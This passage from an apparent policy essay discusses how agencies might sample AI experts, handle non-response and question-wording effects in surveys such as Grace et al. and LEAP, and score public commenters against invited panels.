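### Asking everyone on a list

An agency can also select experts by a fixed rule instead of relying on volunteers or officials' personal choices. For example, it can list everyone who published at certain AI conferences in the past year, then contact all of them or a random sample. Officials then can't favour people they know, and a researcher with moderate views is as likely to get a request as someone with a product to sell.

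But people on the list still decide whether to answer. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed researchers who had published in six leading venues and received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%. At that rate, if 60% of respondents hold a view, the share on the whole list could in principle be anywhere from 9% to 94%, depending on what the others think. A researcher can narrow the range by checking whether respondents resemble the rest in seniority, country or field. The two groups could still differ in opinion, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its future.

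Researchers who have a list of the people asked are still better off than those studying an open docket, because they know how many didn't answer and something about who they are. Nobody can calculate a response rate for a request for information that anyone in the country could have answered.

The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap is hard to explain, since occupations are made up of tasks. Researchers also gave later dates when asked how likely something was to happen by a given year than when asked for the year by which it would reach a given likelihood.

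LEAP also had a problem with wording. One question was about whether panellists in 2030 would describe AI progress as "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". An answer of 23% for "rapid" might mean a 23% chance of rapid progress, or a belief that 23% of panellists would call it rapid. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after a critic identified an error related to this framing.

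An agency that changed one word between two surveys could mistake the effect of the wording for a shift in expert opinion. It could detect the problem by randomly giving each version to half of the experts. For a rule on hiring software, one half might estimate what percentage of qualified applicants a program wrongly rejects, and the other half what percentage it correctly accepts. If the two estimates don't add up to 100%, at least one is unreliable.

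A large sample also shows how much depends on which experts an official chooses. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, but far larger ones between individuals. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%, so a judge who appointed one expert could have heard either answer from someone highly qualified. The experts disagreed partly about whether to believe a company with a commercial interest. Those who gave high chances often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, according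 to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Those who gave low chances mostly ignored or dismissed such statements.

### How to test the channels directly

Neither Tran and colleagues nor Spangher and colleagues checked the technical claims in comments against later results. A researcher could start with old dockets. In 2024, for example, commenters sent the National Telecommunications and Information Administration estimates of how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones, and these are specific enough to check. Coders would need to extract the claims without seeing who made them, and record what would count as correct before looking up the outcomes.

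An agency can't use old dockets to compare commenters fairly with invited experts, because anyone it invited now would already know how things turned out. It would have to plan the comparison in advance. When it opened a request for information, it could include ten questions with measurable answers and put the same ten to a panel that officials chose in their usual way and to a random sample from a list of researchers. All three groups would answer by the same date, without seeing one another's replies.

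A good question would be, "What share of qualified applicants will this hiring program wrongly reject when an auditor tests it on 5,000 past applications?" The agency would have to arrange the audit in advance and ensure the auditor had access to the program. It would also have to ask commenters whether they had seen private test results. A vendor's engineer who had seen them would probably give the best answer, which would favour the open channel, but only if the engineer reported the figure honestly.

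A common way to score forecasts of whether something will happen is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1. A perfect score is 0. On the Olympiad question, the specialists' 8.6% would score 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% would score 0.95. A 50% guess by someone who knew nothing would have scored 0.25, so the specialists were closer than the superforecasters but still badly wrong. Researchers should also score simple formulas, because experts who can't beat a trend line have added little on that question, however well they were chosen.

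Ten questions would be too few to tell whether the panel or the commenters were more accurate. If the panel came closer to the correct answer on seven of them, chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 17% of the time. If it came closer on 70 of 100, chance would be a very poor explanation, provided that the questions were about different things. The answers to a hundred questions about benchmark scores might all depend on whether one new training method worked.

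Besides estimating numbers, experts can point out flaws that no estimate of the error rate would reveal. For example, a commenter may notice that the planned audit leaves out applicants with gaps in their employment. Researchers could list the flaws found after the audit and count how many each group had mentioned beforehand. They should also count false alarms, because otherwise a group could score well by listing every possible flaw.

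A useful warning can also appear false if the agency acts on it. If a commenter predicts that a test will miss certain failures and the agency fixes the test, the corrected test will detect them. Researchers would have to run the original test as well as the corrected one, and score the warning against the original's results.

In the last part of the experiment, sixty officials or judges could each read the answers and reasons from only one of the three groups, assigned at random, and then make their own estimates. The accuracy of those estimates might differ by group even if the experts' own accuracy did not, because some groups may explain their answers better or give so many weak answers that the best one is hard to find. If officials who read the comments were less accurate than the average commenter, the agency would know that the problem was how officials read the comments rather than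 who had submitted them.
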